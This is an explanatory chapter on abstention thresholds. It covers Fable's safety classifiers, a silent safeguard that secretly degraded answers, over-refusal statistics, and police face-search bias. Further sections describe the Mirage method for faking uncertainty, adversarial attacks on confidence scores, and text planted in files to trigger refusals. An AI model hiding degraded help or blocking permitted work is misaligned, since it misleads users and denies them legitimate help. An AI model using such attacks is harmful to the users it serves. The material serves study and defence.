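Anthropic based this design on its earlier classifiers against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes a version that refused 0.05% of real traffic. It reports that testers attacked this version for more than 1,700 hours and that no attack produced detailed answers to all eight target questions. A classifier of this type can be hard to defeat and rarely noticed when its scope is narrow. The much higher refusal rates on Fable come largely from the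 wider scope and the margin that Anthropic chose.

The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, text the user did not type can therefore cause a block, so other people can cause one on purpose.

After most blocks, an Opus model answers instead. Opus 5 currently handles biology and chemistry requests, and the older Opus 4.8 handles offensive cybersecurity requests. The user sees a notice about the switch, and the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. If they do, the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

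Bricken and colleagues warn developers who use the API to set up this fallback on every call. Retry buttons and background tasks often build their own requests, and if one lacks the setting, the user gets a refusal instead of an answer from Opus.

### What the safety margin buys

Suppose a classifier rates how dangerous each request is from 0 to 1, and in tests almost every harmful request scores above 0.6. A cut-off of 0.6 would catch nearly all of them. If engineers set it at 0.3 instead, the system also catches the rare harmful request that scores only 0.4, but it blocks everything else between 0.3 and 0.6, most of which is harmless.

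Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a second reason for such a margin. Many techniques for getting around a classifier unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin, most of them let through requests that were probably harmless anyway. The company made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a cybersecurity request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The announcement illustrates the margin with a diagram but gives no scores, so outsiders cannot check how wide it is.

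Chow's rule shows how a good fallback supports a wide margin. For a danger score, blocking is the cheaper choice when

probability of harm > cost of blocking ÷ cost of a missed harmful request.

Suppose, using invented figures, that failing to block a harmful request does £10 million of damage and an outright refusal costs the user £10. The system should then block any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. If the user instead gets a slightly weaker answer from another model and loses only £1, the threshold drops to one in ten million. At thresholds this low, the decision to block depends on probabilities too small for anyone to measure well. The lower threshold is also justified only if the weaker model would not help a malicious user do the same damage.

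### Anthropic's case for starting broad

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company was no longer certain that this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Scientists need such predictions for gene therapy, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

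Harmful and beneficial requests in biology can be nearly identical. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that sees one request at a time may be unable to distinguish the two purposes from the text alone, wherever engineers set the threshold.

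The company therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It argued that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, whereas a false refusal sends the user to Opus. More than 95% of sessions in its early data involved no fallback. The company's argument is strong for programmers and accountants, who would otherwise have had only Opus, but weak for biologists, who paid for Fable and had nearly every question about their work sent to Opus.

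Customers and researchers immediately complained that the safeguards sometimes fired on the first message of a conversation, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The outlet is a weak source, but the reports are plausible. If a classifier also reads the user's files and memories, its input can include pages of epidemiology along with a disease researcher's greeting.

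Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* called Anthropic's caution understandable, because without safeguards Fable 5 has the same hacking abilities as a model that the company had decided in April not to release to the public.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a fourth safeguard, aimed at people using it to develop competing language models. According to the original system card, quoted in Ready's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), the safeguard would invisibly "limit effectiveness" by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model. It did not block requests or switch models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service.

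Ready, a developer who had trained AI components for a small travel app, objected that a bad answer could now mean that the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or the hidden rule had fired. The crew of Air France 447 faced a similar ambiguity when the stall warning stopped. According to Ready, Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect only 0.03% of developers. But everyone else working on AI components also had reason to doubt a poor answer, because they couldn't rule out the safeguard.

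*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* questioned the scope of the rule. The line between developing frontier language models and doing other AI research, including much safety research, is blurry, and Anthropic's earlier classifiers had often flagged harmless requests. Users cannot report false refusals they cannot see, so the company would have lost the complaints it relies on to find such errors.

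One argument for secrecy is that people probing the system can learn from visible refusals which requests trigger them, so a developer may need a wider margin to compensate. Anthropic nevertheless backed down within two days. In a statement to WIRED quoted by Willison (2026), the company said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether.

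Anthropic revised the system card to describe an ordinary, visible fallback to an Opus model. The category still exists and covers what Anthropic calls a narrow set of tasks, such as designing specialized AI chips or infrastructure for training a model across many machines.

### The July classifier that flagged more harmless code

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's cyber safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

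Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in the report. It concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin, in a routine defensive task. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

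The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not disclose how much more often. By the company's own account, these extra flags affected programmers in order to block something that weaker models could already do. The change may still have been worthwhile, since a gap in the margin can lead attackers to a more serious one. But the company developed the classifier with the government while its model was off the market, so the decision involved restoring access as well as balancing false refusals against missed ones.

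### The August update for biology

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, made new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. After the update, Fable could answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks.

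Some fallbacks are correct, so a fall in fallbacks is not the same as a fall in errors. But the figure is still informative about the launch version. Suppose the old classifier blocked 100 biology requests and the new one blocks 15 of them. If the new one still catches everything harmful that the old one caught, at least 85 of the original 100 blocks were on requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable.

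Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not report the rate of missed refusals before and after retraining. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) presents the update as a relaxation of the rules. Anthropic also says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which can reduce false refusals without adding risk. The looser rules and the better classifier probably both contributed, but the 85% figure does not separate their effects.

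Professional biologists gained little, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered Fable 5's fallback. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. For these users, the company offers verification programmes, in which it assesses the person making the request instead of the request itself.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

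Because Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has stronger hacking abilities than Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its cyber classifiers, but it also narrowed what the classifiers are meant to block. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often a step in an attack.

To estimate false refusals, Anthropic sampled cyber-related conversations from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's had, but more than Opus 5's. The sample may not reflect the true rate, because people who choose Fable may bring harder problems than people who use Opus. Because the language model labeled the conversations according to Anthropic's policy, the test cannot show whether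 that policy is too strict.

In a test for missed refusals, the classifiers flagged every example in Anthropic's set of harmful cyber requests. This is reassuring, but engineers can't learn much from it about where to set the threshold, because a looser one might also have flagged every example. Tests by outside attackers are more informative. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 dual-use questions and 100 harmful ones, and obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

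Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, still with strong cyber and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to recently expanded verification programmes, through which they can apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's help page for all three Fable versions, users should expect high fallback rates even though the models can assist with routine cybersecurity, and a "large fraction" of dual-use biology questions are subject to fallback.

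Anthropic's billing rules give another clue to how well each classifier works. At Fable 5's launch, customers paid nothing for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. Anthropic now charges for such requests in biology, distillation and language-model development, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. Customers therefore also pay when a harmless request in these categories is blocked by mistake. Anthropic chose the three categories because they had the lowest false-refusal rates as of September. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output remain free, which implies that the cybersecurity classifier wrongly blocks requests more often.

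### The refusal rate depends on the questions

The figure of under 5% describes the mixture of sessions that Anthropic's customers happened to start in June. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected results from organizations that tested the same model on other mixtures:

| Inputs to Fable 5 | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Customers' sessions at launch | Under 5% of sessions |
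| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a mixture of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long multi-step tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions at Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

The same classifiers produced all of these rates, which differ because the inputs contained different amounts of science and security content and because the rates were measured over different units. A long task gives the classifiers many more chances to fire than a single question does. A company that wants to know how often Fable will refuse its staff has to measure the rate on its own requests.

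The testers then had to decide how to score refusals. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the answers Opus 4.8 gave in Fable's place and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second by the first method, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th by the second.

These two scores also show roughly how many questions triggered the classifiers. Fable answered 55.56% of the questions correctly by itself, so it cannot have refused more than 44.4%. Opus raised the score by 37.6 percentage points and answered only questions that Fable had refused, so the refusal rate was between about 38% and 44%. Opus got at least 85% of those questions right. The fallback therefore removed most of the harm for someone who wanted an answer to a science question, but someone whose software had no fallback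 configured would have received correct answers to only 55.56% of the questions.

Vals AI's overall index was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. The difference was small because few of the tasks involved a blocked subject. An average over many subjects can therefore hide a near-total refusal in one of them.

The fallback was less effective on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without interruption, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks where Opus took over part of the work, the pass rate was 17.6%. These tasks were different and may have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole difference. The testers also had to search the logs to find out which model had done what, because Claude Code recorded the switch there and not in the answer.

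### How small error rates add up over many calls

An AI agent may call a model hundreds of times while it works through one job. If each call has a 0.1% chance of a false refusal, and the calls are independent, the chance that a run of 500 calls finishes without one is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

About 39% of runs hit at least one false refusal, even though 999 calls in 1,000 go through. If the agent has no fallback, those runs stop. To keep the share of stopped runs below 5%, the developer would need to cut the false-refusal rate from 0.1% to about 0.01% per call.

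With a fallback, the run continues on a weaker model. If the agent stays on that model after the first refusal, as Anthropic recommends, a refusal on the tenth call moves the remaining 490 calls to the weaker model. On average, the weaker model would handle about 21% of the calls in these 500-call runs, which is 213 times the false-refusal rate per call.

Real calls are correlated because an agent rereads the same files and messages at each step. A passage that triggers the classifier once is likely to trigger it again, so some runs collect many refusals while others have none. At the same average refusal rate, this clustering means that fewer than 39% of runs fail. It also makes retries unlikely to work, which is why Bricken and colleagues advise developers not to resend a refused request to the same model. When several agents share a job, only the one that was refused moves to Opus, so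 different parts of the finished work may come from different models.

The same arithmetic applies to the launch figure. If each request has a 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 4.9% of 20-request sessions will include at least one, so "under 5% of sessions" and "one request in 400" can describe the same classifier.

### Most flags are false when harmful requests are rare

A classifier can be accurate on both harmful and harmless requests and still be wrong almost every time it fires. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that the classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests:

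- 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them;
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags about 99,999 of them.

Of about 100,094 flags, 95 are correct, or roughly one in a thousand. The cause is low prevalence, which also made a score of 95% misleading for a rare disease. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.001%.

A second stage can remove most of the false flags. Suppose a slower classifier re-examines the flagged requests, keeps 95% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the others. About 90 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests remain, so one flag in 12 is correct, but the system now misses ten harmful requests instead of five. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the second classifier does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If the first wrongly flags a harmless question about snake venom,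 the second may well do the same.

These numbers are invented, and the true share of harmful requests to Fable is not public. But they illustrate which responses to a flag are reasonable. If only one flag in a thousand is correct, closing the flagged accounts would punish about 999 innocent users for each guilty one. Sending the request to a slightly weaker model does far less damage when the flag is wrong, so a company that responds this way can accept far more false alarms.

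### Lists of words, names and questions

A list responds only to wording, so it may miss the same content in different words. In 2015 the Google Photos app labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologized and removed the label. Tom Simonite of WIRED later tested the app with 40,000 images for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing.

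Rewording a search could get around that list. The app found capuchins and colobuses as long as the search left out the word "monkey", and it also found orangutans and baboons. The model could evidently still recognize many primates, and Google had blocked certain search words. Five years later, Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023) that the app found no gorillas, orangutans or baboons in their test collection. The list had prevented a repeat of a deeply offensive mistake, but it had also blocked every correct search for a gorilla for eight years.

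In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to print certain names, including David Mayer, Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), connected several of the names to complaints about false statements. For example, ChatGPT had claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scandal, had gone to prison for bribery. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and removed that block.

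The rule applied to ChatGPT's reply, so rephrasing the question did not help if the answer still had to contain one of these names. This made the list harder to get around than Google's, but it also affected everyone who shared a listed name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer, for example, could not have used ChatGPT to process the class register.

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI-written search summaries gave misleading ranges for liver blood tests that didn't account for a patient's age or sex. Google removed the summaries for two of the searches, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The Guardian then found that shorter searches for the same information, such as "lft reference range", still produced a summary. When TechCrunch tried these searches several hours after the Guardian's article appeared, they no longer did. Google declined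 to comment on individual removals, so it is unclear whether it had blocked more phrases or the whole subject.

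## Who is treated worse by a fixed threshold, and who can exploit it?

ChatGPT's block on the name David Mayer affected only people who needed to write that name. A numerical threshold applies to everyone, but the system can still abstain more often for one group than for another, and make more mistakes about that group when it does answer.

Suppose that the bank trained its cheque program mostly on the handwriting of customers who went to school locally (group A), with few examples from customers who learned to write abroad (group B). It then tests the program on 1,000 cheques from each group:

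| Score | Group A: cheques | Group A: misread | Group B: cheques | Group B: misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 700 | 7 | 300 | 30 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 200 | 11 | 300 | 30 |
| Below 0.80 | 100 | 32 | 400 | 60 |

Coverage and selective risk at different thresholds follow from these counts:

| Threshold | Group A: coverage | Group A: error rate | Group B: coverage | Group B: error rate | Error rate for everyone |
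|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% | 100% | 12% | 8.5% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 2% | 60% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 1% | 30% | 10% | 3.7% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the program sends 400 of group B's cheques to the clerk, although it had read 340 of them correctly. Group A has only 68 such false refusals. Group B's customers therefore wait more often, and the cheques the program does book for them are five times as likely to be wrong as group A's.

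Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 halves group B's coverage and leaves its error rate at 10%. Part of the overall improvement comes from booking fewer of group B's cheques, whose share of all booked cheques falls from 40% to 30%. An engineer who looks only at the last column would miss this and conclude that 0.90 is the safest threshold.

The score ranks group A's cheques well, since the error rate climbs from 1% in the top band to 32% in the bottom one. For group B it climbs only from 10% to 15%, so a high score is only weak evidence that the reading is right.

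### Abstaining can widen accuracy gaps

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tests for this effect in five datasets, ranging from about 12,000 photographs to 448,000 online comments. In each, models tend to rely on a misleading clue. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients who have no tube, and these may be the ones nobody has diagnosed or treated yet.

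The researchers split each dataset into groups by the right answer and the clue. They trained ordinary models, raised the threshold step by step, and followed the group with the lowest accuracy at the start:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy of the worst group as the model abstained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
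| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Words such as "not" | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy also rose, from 65% to 75%, as average coverage fell to 50%. The second-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. Results were similar when the score came from running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

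Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with a quantity called the *margin*. It equals the model's confidence when the answer is right, and minus its confidence when the answer is wrong, with a 50–50 guess counting as zero confidence. At a threshold τ, the system answers correctly if the margin is at least τ, answers wrongly if it is at most −τ, and abstains in between. So

accuracy = share of margins at or above τ ÷ (share at or above τ + share at or below −τ).

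They proved that raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy on the cases the system answers if the group's accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and never improves it if that figure is below 50%. The proof assumes that the group's margins are spread symmetrically around their average and that the spread is *left-log-concave*, meaning that a plot of the logarithm of the share of margins below each value never bends upwards to the left of the average. Bell curves meet this condition.

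Here are two groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. One curve has its centre at +0.5 and the other at −0.5, and the threshold is 1:

| | Centre at +0.5 | Centre at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 69% | 31% |
| Share answered correctly at the threshold | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Share answered wrongly at the threshold | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Accuracy at the threshold | 82% | 18% |

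Abstaining removes 78% of the first group's wrong answers and 55% of its right ones. In the second group, it removes 55% of the wrong answers and 78% of the right ones. Coverage is the same in both groups, but the accuracy gap between them grows from 38 to 64 points.

A group with accuracy above 50% can still fall further behind the others. The researchers compared each system with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold, but picked them at random regardless of group. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst group. For a group with three times the error rate of the others to do as well as it would under random selection, its proportion of answers with confidence near zero would have to be at least three times theirs, because the system refuses those answers first. In simulations with bell curves, groups rarely met this condition.

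Jones and colleagues had more success training models with group DRO, which minimizes the error of the worst-performing group. These models had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and abstaining then helped the worst group on every dataset, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels for the training data, which developers often lack.

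The researchers chose datasets on which models were already known to rely on misleading clues, so the experiments show that abstention can widen gaps but not how often it does. They measured only accuracy, not the harm of being refused. In the cheque example, group B's customers suffer from both errors and refusals.

### Separate thresholds for each group

One remedy is to give each group its own threshold. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed this in 2016 for yes-or-no decisions, to equalize error rates between groups without retraining the model. Engineers can do the same for abstention.

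Separate thresholds do not equalize error rates in the cheque example. Group A's error rate is 2% at a threshold of 0.80, while group B's is at least 10% at both 0.80 and 0.90. The bank could instead equalize coverage by lowering group B's threshold until the program books 90% of that group's cheques. This would add 300 cheques from the band in which 15% of readings are wrong, raising group B's error rate from 10% to almost 12%. Separate thresholds help when a group's scores are too high or too low but still rank its cases well, which is also when a new threshold fixes drift.

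In *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021) instead train the model so that a given score means the same thing in every group. They prove that abstention then improves performance in all of them.

Separate thresholds also raise practical and legal objections. The system has to know each person's group when it decides, and a bank, for example, may not hold that information or may have no right to use it. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A person refused at 0.85 may also reasonably object that someone else got through at 0.80.

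Each threshold also needs its own tuning data. As an earlier section showed, supporting a claim of a 1% error rate takes about 300 accepted cases with no errors. A separate threshold for each combination of three ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands would mean 24 thresholds and about 7,200 such cases.

### The British police's face-search threshold

British police can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and lists the photographs that score above a threshold, or abstains if none do. A wrong person on the list is a missed refusal, and an empty list when the right person is in the database is a false refusal. Forces make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software.

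The test appears in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody pictures. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people not in it, for whom any match would be false.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match: everyone | False match: white women | False match: Black men | False match: Black women |
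|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

Whether a higher threshold reduces bias depends on how we measure bias. When the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference between the error rates for Black and white women shrinks from 57 percentage points to about 10, but the ratio grows from about 5 to about 100. The difference is the better measure of harm here, because it determines how many more people the software wrongly lists, and a higher threshold reduces the number of people wrongly listed in every group.

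At 0.90, the strictest threshold, the software made no false matches, but its success in finding people still differed by race. It found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

A false match harms someone whose picture is in the database, not the unknown person in the search photograph. The mix of people the police search for also affects who ends up on the lists. When the laboratory weighted its searches to resemble the mix of people arrested, Black women made up about 1% of the searches but 9% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70.

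*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) describes how police responded to the bias, based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the order the following month. The Home Office's summary does not mention the reversal.

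The forces' reason was that the change made searches much less useful. One document described "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit". After the drop, at 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer searches would produce a lead, and some of the lost leads could have identified violent offenders. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that false matches also waste police time.

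It is not publicly known how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 eliminated the false matches and lost only about 8% of the correct ones, which would suggest that most of the lost leads were false. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp. Correct matches from blurred security footage are likely to score lower, so a strict threshold could remove many more of them. People outside the police would need counts of correct and false leads at both settings to judge whether the reversal was a reasonable trade-off.

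The Home Office and the council would not tell the reporters which threshold is now in use, but the Home Office's summary says the rate of correct matches at the police's setting is over 99%. In the laboratory's results, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false match.

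Officials defend this setting by pointing to the human checks that follow a search. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must check every possible match, and the police must look for other evidence before they act. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake.

Police inspectors have since found that the checks do not always happen. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article on the inspectors' November report, some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often.

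Secrecy delayed outside scrutiny. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. It called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. It also announced an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

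Separate thresholds would be hard to apply here because officers would have to guess the ethnicity, sex and age of an unknown person from a poor picture. If they guessed wrong, they would apply the wrong threshold. Setting thresholds by ethnicity alone would not be enough, because at a threshold of 0.80 the false-match rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men.

### Pretending to be uncertain

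The police wanted their system to abstain less often, but a dishonest operator might want its system to abstain more often on certain people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that does not want certain customers. Rejecting them openly could bring a discrimination case, so the lender's model reports low confidence on them, and the lender sends them through a long review with extra paperwork until many give up. Regulators see few rejections and a system that appears cautious.

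The researchers showed that a model's owner can build this behaviour in on purpose. Their method, *Mirage*, trains the model normally on most people. For the targeted group, it trains the model to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with a small extra amount, ε, on the right one. If there are *C* possible answers, the right one gets

ε + (1 − ε)/*C*.

For a yes-or-no question with ε = 0.2, the model's confidence in the right answer is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. The model still picks that answer, but a threshold of 0.80 sends every such applicant to review.

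In one experiment, researchers manipulated a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. They targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted money for home improvements, about 2% of the data. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the manipulation and 91.8% after it. Accuracy within the targeted group also barely changed, at about 94%. An auditor who compared only accuracy, even separately for each group, would miss the manipulation.

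Checking calibration reveals the manipulation, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. Suppose it is 60% confident about 100 targeted applicants and correct on 94 of them. It is also 60% confident about 200 applicants who really are hard to judge, and correct on 120. Overall, it is correct on 214 of 300, or 71%, which is 11 points above its confidence. In the loan experiment, the calibration error at the targeted confidence level was also about 11 points. It was 33 points when the researchers targeted white men in a model that estimates age from faces.

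A lender will not want to hand its model to an auditor, and the auditor cannot simply trust numbers that the lender sends. *Confidential Guardian* deals with this through a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works as follows:

1. The lender commits to a model cryptographically, so it cannot swap in another one during the audit.
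2. The auditor supplies test cases with known answers.
3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that each output came from the committed model.
4. The protocol sorts the outputs into bands of confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band.
5. The auditor learns only whether every band is within a tolerance that both sides knew in advance.

The time and data the proof requires depend on the size of the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per test case for the loan model, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For the face model, the researchers estimate 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000 cases, with more than a terabyte of data to transmit.

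The check doesn't work if the auditor's test cases include too few people from the targeted group, so the auditor needs a rough idea of whom the operator might be targeting. Milder manipulation is also harder to detect, although it separates the targeted people from others less cleanly. Failing the check does not prove bad intent, since models that nobody has manipulated are often badly calibrated too, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further.

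Some abuses would pass the check. A lender could decline to collect useful information about people from one district, and the model's uncertainty about them would then be real. It could also run a fair model and threshold but make the review slow and unpleasant. Auditors would have to examine the lender's data and review process separately from the check. The proof also protects customers only if the lender uses the committed model for its real decisions.

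### Attacks on the confidence score

People outside the organization can exploit a threshold through the inputs they send. One long-known method is to make small changes to an input so that the model becomes confident in a wrong answer. A forger might alter a cheque in ways a clerk would not notice, so that the program reads a larger amount and gives the reading a score of 0.99. The threshold offers no protection, because it sends only low-scoring cheques to the clerk.

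*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that an attacker can corrupt a model's confidence scores without changing its answers. Very small changes to photographs made image classifiers more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

In the first example, the program read seven of the ten cheques correctly, and the six with the highest scores, which were booked, included one error. If an attacker made the three misread cheques score highest, all three would be booked, and the error rate among booked cheques would rise from 17% to 50%. Overall accuracy would stay at 70%, so a company that monitored only that figure would see no change. The clerk would receive four cheques, all read correctly, and might conclude that the threshold was too strict.

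Developers can train a model on manipulated inputs so that it learns to resist them. This takes more computation than ordinary training, often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and protects best against the kinds of manipulation used in training. Averaging several models is not a dependable defence, since Galil and El-Yaniv's attack also worked on ensembles.

A simpler protection is to have people check a random sample of the cases the system accepted, whatever their scores. If each check costs £1, checking 2% of booked cheques adds 2p to the average cost of a booking. Random checks catch an attack that affects many cheques but will usually miss a single forgery, so the bank might also check every cheque above a certain amount.

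### Making a system refuse everyone else

An attacker can also cause harm by triggering refusals. Lorenz and others showed in 2023 that tampering with training data can make a system abstain on many inputs (summarized by Rabanser and colleagues), which leaves it less available or more dependent on costly human review.

Ordinary requests can have a similar effect if they fill the review queue. The company in the earlier example can review 800 requests a day, about as many as its system refers. If an attacker submits 1,000 more each day that the system is certain to refer, the queue will receive about 1,800 a day. Staff who reviewed them in random order would reach only about 44% of the genuine ones on the first day, and the backlog would grow by about 1,000 a day.

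The company can limit how many referrals each account may cause, but this also restricts its busiest honest customers, and an attacker may open more accounts. The company can also relax the rule when the queue is long, as Waymo now does at dark traffic signals during a blackout. This keeps the service running, but an attacker could then weaken the check by filling the queue.

Language models can also be exploited through the text they read. As the previous section explained, Anthropic's checks on its Fable models can block a request because of text in a file or search result. Someone who wanted to stop Fable from analysing a document could therefore add a passage on a restricted subject. Anyone who asked Fable about the document might then get an answer from a weaker model. If they had turned off automatic switching, the conversation would pause instead, and software with no fallback would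 receive a refusal. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, so the added passage could also cost users money.

Checking only what the user types would prevent this, but it would let a malicious user put a dangerous request in a file. A developer could instead remove the passage that triggered the check and send a second request, though the answer might be incomplete. Telling users which source caused the block would let them remove it themselves, but would also help attackers probe the classifier.

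## Is a learned abstention rule safer than a hand-set one?

Many of the failures in earlier sections happened because a rule compared one score with one number and ignored everything else. A learned rule can use the rest of the input and take account of the person who receives the case. In the experiments described here, learned rules often make fewer errors on data similar to their training data. They still fail when the data change, and their mistakes are harder to find by inspection.

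### The case for hand-set rules

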